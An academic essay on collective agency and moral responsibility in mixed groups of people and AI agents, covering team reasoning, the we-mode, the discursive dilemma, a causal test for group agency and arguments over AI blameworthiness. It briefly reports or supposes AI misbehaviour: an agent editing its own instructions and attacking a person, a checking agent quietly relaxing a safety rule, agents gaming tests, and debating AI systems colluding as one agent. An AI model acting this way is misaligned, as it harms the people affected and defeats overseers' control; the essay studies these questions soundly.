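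In his example, a person and a robot are building a tower of blocks. One of them has to place the first brick, but both would like to save effort. Each assigns a value of 4 to waiting while the other places the brick, 2 to both waiting, 1 to placing it while the other waits, and 0 to both grabbing it. Waiting is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both wait and the tower doesn't get built.

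Suppose they agree to score outcomes for the team instead. The person is closer to the brick, so the team gets 4 if the person places it, 3 if the robot does, 2 if both wait and 0 if both grab it. Their interests no longer conflict, but as in Hi-Lo there are two equilibria, one where the person places the brick and one where the robot does. A team-reasoning robot compares the combinations, finds that the team does best if the person places the brick, and waits. A person reasoning the same way picks up the brick, and neither has to say anything.

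The same method can lead one team member to help another. Suppose a person and a robot are searching an area for a missing person, and the human searcher doesn't reappear from behind an obstacle. The best plan for the team may now be for the robot to go and look for the searcher.

Hakli presented this method as a sketch that needed testing. It works without communication only if the members score plans the same way and one plan is clearly best. Even then, the members have to keep to the plan, which the language-model agents in Yao and colleagues' bargaining game sometimes failed to do. But those agents were also pursuing private projects, which Hakli's method requires members to put aside, so the game does not directly test his method.

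### Accepting a plan and calculating one

Hakli describes two ways of using his method. People and robots can form real groups that decide together how to score plans. Alternatively, the robot can "simulate" a group by using a preprogrammed scoring rule to predict which plan a team would choose, and adjusting the rule when the person does something else. It is doubtful whether such a robot is in the we-mode.

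In Gold and Sugden's view, a choice is collective because of the reasoning that led to it. They point out that two players can both choose High for purely individual reasons, for example because each thinks the other equally likely to choose either option. The robot's success would therefore not settle whether its choice was collective. But the robot does rather well by their standard, since its reasoning starts from the team's goal.

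The robot also seems to have two of Tuomela's marks of the we-mode. It acts on a fact about the group, and it satisfies the collectivity condition because "the tower is finished" cannot be true for the robot and false for the person. That condition concerns only whether the goal is met, so the robot does not need a stake in the tower to satisfy it.

Collective commitment is much harder for the robot. Somebody else chose its scoring rule, which Hakli explicitly allows, so the robot itself has accepted nothing. Nothing binds it either. If it stops halfway, its partner may be annoyed but would hardly accuse it of breaking its word. Engineers could build a robot that refuses to leave a plan until the other members release it, and for many practical purposes that would be enough. But they could also remove that refusal without asking the group. The robot would keep to the plan because of the engineers'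 decision, so the joint commitment that Gilbert describes would still be missing.

Sugden's version of team reasoning raises a similar difficulty. A person has to endorse this way of reasoning, much as a country ratifies a treaty that takes effect only once enough other countries have ratified it. A well-configured robot can assure its partner that it will act as someone who had endorsed team reasoning would, but it is less clear that the robot has endorsed it.

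Objecting that the robot is only playing a part is not enough, though. Tuomela and Mäkelä themselves compare the attitudes people have as group members to those of an actor in a play. A club treasurer, for example, may argue for thrift at a meeting and be generous at home. If human members also play parts, the difference between them and the robot must lie in how the robot came to have its part.

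In *We-mode as Layered Agency*, Schwengerer describes the we-mode as a temporary layer of agency, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work on games. Someone playing Super Mario Kart temporarily adopts the goal of winning the race, while their ordinary concerns stay in the background and can interrupt if something more important comes up. In Schwengerer's account, the we-mode works the same way, except that people set its fixed points by committing themselves jointly. He also relaxes the collectivity condition, so a footballer's goal of passing the ball while playing for the team is a we-mode goal even if no teammate shares it.

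Relaxing the condition makes room for an AI agent that chooses its own subgoals, but the idea of a layer raises a problem for a robot whose only goal is the team's. Such a robot has nothing beneath the layer, so it has no concerns of its own to set aside and none that could interrupt when the team's plan becomes unacceptable. Hakli sees a possible advantage in this, since people find it hard to ignore their private goals and engineers can build robots without any. That is a good reason to expect smooth coordination, but it is also a reason to doubt the robot's commitment, because a member that could not have declined has not really agreed.

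Current AI agents are harder to classify than Hakli's robot. Training gives a language model general dispositions that sometimes lead it to refuse an instruction, and these work somewhat like the concerns in Schwengerer's background. Anyone who dismisses these dispositions because the developer put them there has to explain why a person's values are the person's own, since people do not choose their upbringing either.

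### How acceptance could make a group responsible

Tuomela and Mäkelä argue that a well-functioning we-mode group can be morally responsible for what it does. They start from the view that an agent is responsible for a fault if the action expresses the agent's own commitments or judgements about what matters. They argue that groups have such judgements because members make proposals, jointly accept some, and treat the result as the group's position. That position may be a compromise, so it need not be any member's personal view.

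In the philosopher Robert Kane's theory, people are responsible for acting in character if they formed that character through earlier free actions. Tuomela and Mäkelä think a group does something similar when its members adopt an ethos. From then on, members may not act against the ethos, and only a collective decision can change it. The ethos also gives the group a kind of control, because it rules out some actions and motivates members to take others. If the members freely accepted the ethos and have made it their own, the group is responsible in roughly the way a person is.

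The group's members remain responsible too, each for their own part and, to some extent, for what the others do as members. A member who had no direct part in causing the harm and publicly opposed it can escape at least some of this responsibility.

A group can deserve blame for harm it did not intend. According to Tuomela and Mäkelä, a group is to blame only if it ought to have done something incompatible with what it did, and its members knew this or should have known it. It can then be to blame for harm that it foresaw or should have foreseen from its actions, and for harm that it chose not to prevent. The same applies to negligent mistakes and to the acts of dissident members whom it should have stopped.

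Tuomela and Mäkelä acknowledge that the argument rests on an analogy. A group has no mind apart from the attitudes people attribute to it, and it can act only through members who function as "sentient and morally sensitive human beings". A critic might conclude that only those members are responsible. Tuomela and Mäkelä can reply that a group's judgement may not be the judgement of any individual. This reply is more persuasive for a committee whose policy nobody much likes than for three friends who agree about everything.

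### Members who accept and members who are configured

Imagine that three people and two AI agents translate medical leaflets for refugees. The people have agreed on an ethos that the work should be free and quick and that every dose should be checked twice. They have put the same text into the agents' instructions. One agent translates and the other checks. A leaflet goes out with the wrong dose, and a patient becomes ill.

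Suppose the people knew that the checking agent often skipped tables, and sent out the leaflet anyway. They had accepted a standard and negligently failed to meet it, so on Tuomela and Mäkelä's conditions the group is to blame, even though the agents accepted nothing. But then the responsible group seems to consist of only the three people. Tuomela and Mäkelä say that people a company hires temporarily for particular tasks are more like its "tools" than its members. If that is true of some human workers, it is hard to see why an agent that merely has the ethos in its instructions should count as a member.

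One might answer that ordinary employees do not choose their company's ethos either, and many follow it for the money. Tuomela and Mäkelä allow that a company can come close to being a we-mode group if its employees have the right attitudes and are able to leave. An AI agent might have something like these attitudes, but it cannot leave, so it is more like a soldier in another of their examples, an army unit under a dictator who severely punishes disobedience. Normally the dictator alone is fully responsible as a member of the group, although the soldiers keep some personal responsibility. In the translation group, the three people together are in the dictator's position. Whether the agents keep any personal responsibility, as the soldiers do, depends on whether they have moral grasp.

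The verdict is less clear if an agent can edit its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could. Suppose the checking agent has changed the rule to require only one check when a deadline is close, and nobody has read the new version. A person who did this would be a dissident, but it is odd to call the agent a dissident, since it never accepted the rule. The people are still to blame if they should have noticed the change. If they could not reasonably have known, the faulty leaflet does not express anything they accepted, and Tuomela and Mäkelä's argument gives no reason to blame the group.

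The number of people also matters. If agents replace two of the three volunteers, collective acceptance disappears, because only one person's policy and four systems that apply it remain. MJ Rathbun and its operator were in this position at best, so on this account there was no we-mode group to blame for the attack on Shambaugh. Hakli and Mäkelä go further and argue against holding hybrid groups of humans and robots responsible at all.

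Adding people does not always restore the group's responsibility. An AI agent might draft an ethos that fifty employees approve without reading or discussing it. The argument for group responsibility depends on the ethos expressing the members' judgement, and this one hardly would, although they had formally accepted it. Each employee could still deserve blame for approving something they had not read.

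## When a mixed organisation is an agent in its own right

Tuomela ties a group's responsibility to what its members have accepted, and AI agents fit badly into such a group because it is doubtful whether they accept anything. Christian List and Philip Pettit require less of the members. In their theory, a group agent is an organised collective with its own beliefs, goals and actions, and its members need not share or even like its aims. That leaves room for a mixed group agent, made up of people and AI agents, though it is hard to distinguish one from a person using a lot of software.

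### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

List counts anything as an agent if it has beliefs (states that represent how things are), has goals (states that represent how it would like things to be), and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. So do many animals and, in List's view, some robots, companies and states. An agent need not be conscious on this account. List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and rules of procedure instead of electronics.

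Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent, as List's example of the cooperating villagers showed. The same is true of workers on strike, but a trade union with officers, a rulebook and a strike fund can have a policy that outlasts the people who voted for it. Group agents often rely on joint action to get things done, but their members may still disagree bitterly, and a company can have a strategy even while its directors are fighting over it.

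MJ Rathbun and its operator had no procedure for turning their two sets of views into one, so they look more like the strikers than the union.

### Why List thinks group agents are real

"Microsoft wants to increase its profits" could be shorthand for a claim about Microsoft's managers or shareholders. List argues that such statements are often literally true, and his argument has two premises:

- **Premise 1.** We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as agents.
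- **Premise 2.** If we cannot explain how something behaves without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.
- **Conclusion.** We have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from the social sciences. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a rational agent, and theorists of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union. A profit-maximising firm may even fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. The second premise applies to groups a rule that people already follow in physics, where they believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. The justification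 is provisional because a better theory might not need the fields or the firms. The argument covers only collectives for which the first premise is true, so it excludes the pedestrians on a street, whose behaviour nobody explains by treating them as a single agent.

An individualist will reject the first premise. A company cannot act unless some of its members do, so a complete account of what every member thinks and does would seem to leave nothing for the company's own beliefs to explain. List does not dispute the starting point, and *Group agency and social ontology* describes the theory he developed with Pettit as having "individualistic" foundations. He replies that even if the members' attitudes determine the group's attitudes, they may do so indirectly, so knowing what each member thinks about a question may not tell us what the group thinks about it.

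### A panel of two people and an AI

The evidence for this reply comes from a puzzle about courts. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in 1986, although *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit calls the general form the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that tries to give reasons for its decisions.

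Suppose that two people and an AI agent sit on a panel that approves medical devices. The panel approves a device only if the data are sound and the risk is low. They vote as follows:

| | Are the data sound? | Is the risk low? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second person** | Yes | No | No |
| **AI agent** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

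Although every member is consistent, the majority accepts both conditions for approval and then refuses to approve. This happens because a different pair of members supports each condition, and only the first person belongs to both pairs.

The panel rejects the device if it votes directly on the conclusion. If it instead votes on the two premises and infers the conclusion from them, it approves the device against the wishes of two of its three members. Pettit mentions a third option that lawyers tend to overlook, which is to keep the majority against approval and give up one of the premises. The panel could, for instance, record that the risk is not low, although two members think it is.

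With a third premise, a group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In Pettit's example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise and so opposes the sacrifice. But each premise has two votes out of three, so if they vote on the premises, the company makes the sacrifice anyway.

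Pettit describes this as a choice between responding to the members' views and keeping the group's views consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can at once accept every combination of individually consistent votes, always produce a complete and consistent set of group views, count all members equally, and settle each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A panel that required unanimity would avoid contradicting itself, but in this case it would have no view on anything.

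Changing the AI's votes shows how much depends on the procedure. If the two people vote as before, there are four possibilities:

| AI's view of the data | AI's view of the risk | Result if the panel votes on the premises | Result if it votes on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Low | Approve | Approve |
| Sound | Not low | Reject | Reject |
| Not sound | Low | Approve | Reject |
| Not sound | Not low | Reject | Reject |

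When the panel votes on the premises, the AI's vote on the data makes no difference, because both people accept the data, but its vote on the risk decides the outcome. In the original case, the AI's favourable vote on risk gets the device approved, even though the AI would reject the device. When the panel votes on the conclusion, the device is approved only if the AI accepts both the data and the risk. A software update that made the AI less strict about data could therefore change the decision when the panel votes on the conclusion, but not when it votes on the premises.

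The table also shows that nobody could explain this panel's decisions from its human members alone, since the panel can decide either way when the same two people hold the same opinions. List points out that the attitudes of an AI system's designers and operators may causally influence the system's own attitudes without determining them. An individualist could reply by counting the AI as one more individual.

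The individualist can give a better reply by including the procedure in the explanation. Three sets of votes and the rule "decide the premises first" are enough to predict the approval, without any mention of what the panel believes. For a single meeting, this seems right. Talking about the panel's beliefs becomes useful when earlier decisions constrain later ones. Pettit notes that a group that settles questions one at a time will eventually face one whose answer follows from its earlier decisions. If the panel has ruled that a certain type of trial produces sound data, and next year treats that as settled although two new members disagree, it is acting on a belief that most of its present members do not hold. The case for a group agent is much stronger when a panel does this than when it starts afresh at every meeting.

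Members may also vote insincerely. *Groups as fictional agents* (2025) argues that a close look at how individuals interact within a group undermines the case for realism, and that group agency is at best a useful fiction. Strategic voting illustrates the worry. If the panel votes on the premises, the second person can see that the device is heading for approval and can stop it by pretending to doubt the data. The premise about the data then fails by two votes to one and the panel rejects the device, as it would have if it had voted on the conclusion. If members regularly do this, their preferences explain the result and the procedure makes little difference.

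This is a serious problem for realism about some committees, but it depends on members who care more about the outcome than about answering truthfully, and who know roughly how the others will vote. Engineers can partly control both in an AI member. They could give one copy of the AI only the data and another copy only the question about risk, so that neither could trade one answer for the other. Nobody can divide a human member this way. But a badly instructed AI might vote strategically more often than any human, so whether the panel has views of its own may depend on the AI's settings.

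### A causal test

List's first premise depends on when treating a group as an agent helps to explain what it does, but he gives no exact test for this. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose one. They start with a detailed model that contains every member's decisions and shows what influences what. They then look for a simpler model in which one agent with one goal replaces several members. If the simpler model faithfully summarises the detailed one, the group is a collective agent.

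Faithfulness is demanding because the simpler model has to predict correctly when someone intervenes, for instance by changing a member's preferences or the rewards on offer, as well as when everything runs as usual. The single agent must also respond rationally to its goal. Anything, even a stone, can pass as an agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least some circumstances.

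Their main example is a type of machine-learning system called actor-critic. One part, the critic, tries only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The other part, the actor, picks the action the critic rates highest. So neither part is trying to obtain the reward itself.

Suppose action A leads to a sunny state 80% of the time and action B does so 30% of the time, and the system earns a reward with probability 0.9 in the sunny state and 0.1 otherwise. An accurate critic rates A at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and B at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the actor chooses A. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the ratings become 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor switches to B. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of the probabilities in their one-step model. The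 proof also explains how the system as a whole can have a reason to influence which state it ends up in, even though a standard analysis of each part separately finds no such reason in either.

A shared goal does not guarantee a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with two agents in what is effectively the Hi-Lo game, where best replies can leave both players stuck on the worse option. A single agent in control of both choices would never do that, so a model that treats the pair as one agent predicts their behaviour wrongly, and the pair does not count as one. The pair would become one agent if each member chose on the correct assumption that the other would adapt, and team reasoning should have the same effect.

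Real groups will rarely match a simple model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction was *aq − bq² − dQ²*, where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but the world total harms everyone. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with preferences of the same form. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution levels would stay the same.

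| How the country decides | Prediction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| It collects everyone's preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile, and picks the best total | 95.0% lower |
| It takes the median vote | 88.6% lower |
| It follows one citizen, drawn at random | 9.3% higher |

The first method, known as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, had to have an exact summary because adding up the citizens' preferences gives a formula of the same form as the one the researchers assumed for the country. The median result is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. The random dictator fails because successive decisions may come from people who want different things, even though each decision is consistent on its own. To be an agent, a group therefore needs both consistent decisions and a goal that stays the same from one decision to the next, or at least changes in ways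 that an observer can predict.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and did not test language-model agents. They suggest applying the method to safety schemes in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Such a scheme would no longer protect anyone if the two systems behaved like one agent with a goal of its own. The method ignores what members think of each other or feel they owe each other, so it can detect a collective agent where Gilbert and Tuomela would see no genuine group. This is an advantage when looking for dangerous combinations of AI systems.

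### Functional hybrid collective agents

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), an article from Zhejiang University, argues that people and machines can form "functional hybrid collective agents" without shared consciousness if they meet three criteria. Their goals must be aligned. Their abilities must complement each other, as when a doctor understands a patient's circumstances and an AI finds patterns in thousands of scans. And their interaction must be stable, so that they keep adjusting to each other and recover from errors. The humans remain agents within the system and keep control over its goals.

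The danger is that almost any useful object would count as part of somebody's mind. A scholar who uses a search engine to write a paper has a goal and a complementary tool, but it would be absurd to conclude that the search company's servers are part of her thinking. The article calls this problem "cognitive bloat". To avoid it, the article counts a component only if the system cannot do without it and it is inseparable from the way the system processes information. The human's and the machine's processing must also merge through continuous feedback in both directions, which the article calls "strong equivalence". If they produce similar results side by side without merging, the article calls this "weak equivalence".

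This stricter standard excludes the search engine, but it may also exclude the article's own best cases. The article says that diagnostic AI lacks strong equivalence because it cannot understand a patient's emotions or ethical dilemmas, yet it later gives a radiologist and an AI detecting tumours together as an example of successful integration. If strong equivalence is necessary, as the conclusion states, the article has not shown that this pair qualifies. Many radiologists could also work without the AI, though more slowly and less accurately. The article acknowledges that strong equivalence is still hard to measure accurately.

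Goal alignment is a doubtful criterion too. The actor and the critic act as one agent despite having different goals, while the two Hi-Lo players share a goal and may not do so. List allows for group agents whose members are in persistent conflict. The article's standard is even stricter than a common goal, since it requires the AI to follow society's ethical norms and serve long-term human interests. A criminal gang can be a group agent without meeting either requirement, though both are desirable in an AI.

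The article is more useful as a description of what makes human-machine teams work well. Its discussion of breakdowns is especially sensible, such as when an AI receives data unlike its training data or people misread its output. A hybrid that stops working whenever this happens will not have stable beliefs or goals under any theory of what those are.

### From a chatbot to a company

The first case is a tenant who uses a chatbot to write a complaint to her landlord. On List's account, there is no reason to ascribe beliefs or goals to the pair, because the tenant's own goals and a capable tool explain the letter. The discursive dilemma cannot arise either, since it requires at least three members. If she and the chatbot disagree about a sentence, she decides. The hybrid account leads to the same conclusion, because she could have written the letter herself and one conversation is hardly a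 stable interaction.

The causal test gives a less clear result. A model that treats the tenant and her chatbot as a single agent with the tenant's aims might predict the letters very well, even if those aims changed. But that agent would just be the tenant, with help writing. The actor-critic system pursues a reward that neither of its parts is trying to obtain, whereas the tenant and her chatbot pursue what she already wanted. Passing the causal test shows that the pair can be modelled well as one agent, but showing that this agent is new requires a further argument.

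Suppose an engineer asks forty AI agents to translate a large program into another language. Some write code, others test it, and three reviewers vote on each piece before the system accepts it. The engineer sets the goal and checks the results each morning. This system can easily meet List's conditions. Its task list and test results serve as its beliefs, the finished program is its goal, and access to the code is its means of acting. If the reviewers vote separately on whether a piece is correct and whether it is secure, the system can accept code that two of the three would have rejected, while the engineer is asleep and has no opinion on it.

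It is less obvious that the engineer is a *member* of this agent. If she only sets the goal, she resembles the owner of a firm that AI agents run. If her morning decisions become rules that the reviewers apply to later pieces, she is part of how the system forms its views, and it is reasonable to call the system a mixed group agent. Oddly, on the hybrid account, the case for calling the system a hybrid agent weakens as it needs her less, even though it may be getting steadily better at acting as one agent.

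The causal test is easier to apply to this system than to almost any human organisation, because the engineer can change one agent's instructions, run the job again and compare the results. She could ask for a smaller program instead of a faster one and see whether the writers, testers and reviewers all adjust. If they do, the system is well described as a single agent with that goal. The description doesn't fit if the writers make the program smaller while the reviewers keep rejecting their work for being slow. She may also find that the system has been pursuing a goal she never gave it, such as passing the tests whether or not the program works.

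A company with AI staff is the clearest group agent of the three. It has accounts, contracts and policies that survive changes of personnel, and it was presumably an agent when all its employees were human. It would still be one if software replaced the sales department, just as it would if new people did. Being an agent is not enough to make the company blameworthy, since an agent can have beliefs and goals without understanding right and wrong. The company becomes a *mixed* group agent when AI agents help to form its views, for example by assessing risks that its rules require it to consider. An AI that only sends out invoices is closer to equipment than to a member of the group.

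The causal test would check whether the company still responds as one agent when prices, laws or its owners' wishes change. A company might do badly on this test if its purchasing agent saves money by choosing parts that its repair agent then pays to replace, but so would many companies without any AI. The hybrid account would exclude many more, because few companies have deeply integrated their goals with long-term human interests.

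Using copies of one model creates a further problem. If a committee has five directors and ten identical AI agents, each with one vote, and the agents always answer alike, they win every vote. The committee will never face the discursive dilemma, because one consistent member in effect decides everything. The company may still be an agent, with its own money and obligations, but on these questions it no longer has views independent of the model's. Giving the copies different information or instructions, or a single vote between them, could restore some disagreement.

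## Whether an AI system can itself deserve blame

A company can be an agent without understanding right and wrong, and so can an AI system. MJ Rathbun had a goal, picked its own means and wrote fluently about injustice, but that does not settle whether it deserved blame for attacking Shambaugh. Many philosophers would say that it could not have deserved blame. Some of their reasons would apply to almost any machine that people could build, while others would apply only to the machines that exist now.

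### An engineered character

Critics of robot responsibility usually argue that responsibility requires a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion. Engineers then reply that they will build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) avoid this exchange by supposing that a robot is conscious, has emotions and can reflect critically on its values. They argue that it may still not be responsible because of how it came to be this way.

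They rely on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly erase Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant way. Autonomy must then depend partly on how a person acquired her values.

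For robots, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a compelled value, meaning one that it had no say in acquiring and cannot shed.
3. Engineers give a robot its basic goals, and the robot cannot shed them.
4. So a robot is not responsible for actions that stem from those goals.

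Mele's brainwashing example is relevant to a new robot even though the robot, unlike Beth, has no earlier values to erase. Mele also imagines a devil who creates a person with unsheddable values already in place, and he counts these values as compelled too. Learning doesn't remove the problem, because a robot that learns by reinforcement needs something to maximise before it will do anything, and engineers have to supply it.

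People also start life with desires they did not choose and cannot shed. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only some kinds of outside causes rule out autonomy. However, they add that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, which makes it hard to excuse robots without excusing everyone. For example, people evolved a craving for sugar that they had no chance to reject. If it makes no difference that an engineer gave the robot its goal, the craving looks as compelled as that goal.

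They could answer that people can change most of their other values. They describe a mercenary, raised by a tyrannical father, who grows uneasy about the killing and becomes a peace activist, and they doubt that anyone could tell this story about a robot. But they have already granted that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt the ones with the best reasons behind them, so it might well change as the mercenary did. If it could not, their argument would rest on the robot's lack of a capacity, which is the kind of argument they wanted to avoid.

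### Designed from the start

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, tests the argument on people designed from the start. In another of Mele's stories, the goddess Diana assembles a fertilised egg so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate rationally and then do exactly what she wants. Ernie is more like a robot than Beth is, because he never had other values for Diana to erase.

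Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson think responsibility depends on what people are like, however they became that way. On their view both Beth and Ernie can be responsible, which is hard to accept in Beth's case. John Martin Fischer treats the two differently because brainwashing replaces a person's own way of reasoning with someone else's, whereas Ernie has only ever had one way of reasoning, so it is his. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* makes the related point that if people lack responsibility because their existing capacities were bypassed, this cannot explain why Ernie would lack it. Mele has written that anyone who thinks people can be responsible in a world where earlier causes fix everything should regard Ernie as free and responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä borrow Mele's theory, but he gives them little support in Ernie's case, which is the one most like a robot's.

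Gudmunsen nevertheless agrees with them that Ernie is not responsible, and looks for a difference between Ernie and everyone else. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent is not responsible for an action if *another agent's* action is its causal source, roughly the factor with the strongest and most reliable connection to it. Diana is the causal source of what Ernie does. Evolution does not excuse people, because it is a force and not an agent. Having parents does not excuse them either, because the decision to have a child determines very little of what the child will later do.

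On this view, a designer could build a responsible machine by letting random or evolutionary processes shape it. Gudmunsen prefers evolution, because random desires would probably not form a coherent agent, and holds that every existing designed system fails the test. But none of these positions rules out designing a responsible agent. Frankfurt and Watson hold that an agent's origin does not prevent it from being responsible, Fischer accepts design from scratch, and Gudmunsen thinks it depends on the method of design.

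### Why companies might be different

Companies are artificial too, so the argument from design could rule out blaming them as well as robots. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that design resembles covert manipulation but argues that companies can still be blamed. If someone secretly blocks all of a man's options except those that hurt his neighbour, and he gladly picks one, he is still to blame. But if they alter his mind so that he cannot conceive of doing anything else, he is not. Courtenage thinks that a machine's design affects it in the second way, by setting what it wants and how it chooses.

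A company's founders also give it aims and procedures, but its members have wills that the founders did not design. Members may come to care about the environment and rewrite the company's policies. In Courtenage's view, manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and in a company it is partial. A machine's users have free will too, but they are not parts of the machine. A machine also cannot free itself by rewriting its own code, because the standards it used to evaluate each change would come from its original design. On this account, MJ Rathbun's changes to its personality file would not have made it responsible.

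Hakli and Mäkelä also start from a company's dependence on its members, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Courtenage. They place the ultimate responsibility with the members, because a group acts only through people who remain in control of what they do. A robot can run without anyone controlling it, so in this respect it is a better candidate for responsibility than a group. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree with Courtenage about whether a free member makes the company itself free or only shows that somebody in the company is.

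Courtenage allows one exception for machines. Someone might build a robot with the general goal of making people happy and leave it to learn how, and such a weak design might leave it enough freedom to be responsible. He does not say how weak the design must be. Today's language models seem closer to this robot than to his example of facial-recognition software, because much of a model's character comes from training on a vast amount of text by people its developers have never met. If partial manipulation does not excuse a company, it is not obvious why a partly designed character should excuse a model.

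The same fact makes Gudmunsen's verdict on existing systems less secure. The developers of MJ Rathbun's models made the attack possible, but that is not enough to make their choices its causal source, since Shambaugh's parents also made it possible in a sense. The developers' choices would need a stronger and more reliable connection to the attack than anything in the agent, such as its personality file or its reasoning that day. That connection may be weak when a model does something its developers neither wanted nor expected. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes Herdova's proposal that Ernie lacks full responsibility because he is Diana's tool, partly because she *ensures* what he will do. Developers often cannot ensure what a model will do, although they deliberately shape its character in later training and keep adjusting it until they are satisfied.

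### Commitments and meaning

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues from how language models work. He says responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself, taking an action as its own and answering for it. A person who deliberately deceives someone does this, but a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure does not.

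Commitment in turn requires intrinsic intentionality, which means that the agent's thoughts are about something *for the agent*. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to its users. The agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own.

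Keshet argues that language models lack both. At each step, a model calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), and a sampling procedure picks a token. The answer may differ on the next run, but this randomness is not choice. Models that reason at length before answering generate that reasoning in the same way, and the system selects among possible answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score. So the models do not weigh reasons *as* reasons, which even philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism require.

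Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this adds little to the argument. An engineer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and hardly anyone would think that this changed whether the model was an agent. The important question is whether the process behind the probabilities responds to reasons. Calling it statistical does not answer that, any more than a list of firing neurons shows whether a person had a reason. Keshet also describes models that learn only to predict existing text and never sample during training. Developers now also train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. The description of a system that only imitates text therefore no longer fits, although this does not show that anything has meaning for the model.

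Keshet's requirement of intrinsic intentionality is also a problem for anyone who thinks Volkswagen deserved blame, because a company's accounts and policies seem to mean something only to the people who read them. Perhaps a company can get meaning from its employees, much as it gets free will from them in Courtenage's account. If it can't, Keshet's requirement excuses Volkswagen too. People who believe that only individuals can be guilty can accept that result, but anyone who thinks companies can be guilty needs a weaker requirement, and an AI system might meet it.

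The claim about commitment is easier to test. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people keep track of speakers' commitments and assess a model's outputs as part of this practice, but that the model itself doesn't keep track of commitments. This description fits the bargaining agents that Yao and colleagues studied well, since they sometimes dropped their own proposals without saying so. It would be harder to apply to an agent that recorded its promises, checked its plans against them and objected when a partner broke an agreement.

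### Blame without commitment

One kind of blame may not require commitments. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) defend "attributability", in which an agent is blameworthy if its conduct makes it fitting to attribute a bad quality to it. If one woman steps on a man's foot because someone pushed her, and another does it to hurt him, both cause the same pain but only the second shows cruelty.

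Altehenger and colleagues compare a human taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber. Travis cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane, sees that nobody is watching and runs him over, because stopping would take time. Tesber has the same goal, and in the same situation it makes the same calculation and runs the man over. Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to what is right, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is indifferent in the same literal sense. On the theory they use, lacking good will means lacking certain desires for what is right or good, and a machine's lack of these desires can explain what it does.

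But a wolf also lacks those desires, and people do not blame wolves. Travis seems worse than a wolf because he could understand why the man in the lane matters, and nothing in the story suggests that Tesber could. A taxi run by a language model would be a better candidate for blame. It could explain at length why nobody should run people over, and if it ran someone over anyway, its conduct would look more like Travis's, though this depends on whether being able to give the explanation amounts to moral understanding.

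Recent evidence on models' moral reasoning is mixed. Keshet's *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, as when a model insists that people ought to keep their promises and later justifies breaking one. Keshet also cites a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that found amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions.

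Biases alone do not exempt a model from blame, since people have them too and still deserve blame. Instability is a more serious problem, because a model that defends whatever view a question seems to invite may have no judgement of its own that its conduct could express. But newer models may be steadier than those of early 2025, and a good lawyer can argue either side and still have a view. None of this evidence affects Hakli and Mäkelä's argument, because they grant robots full moral understanding. The evidence also does not settle whether models have intrinsic intentionality, since Keshet could say that even perfectly consistent answers mean nothing to the model.

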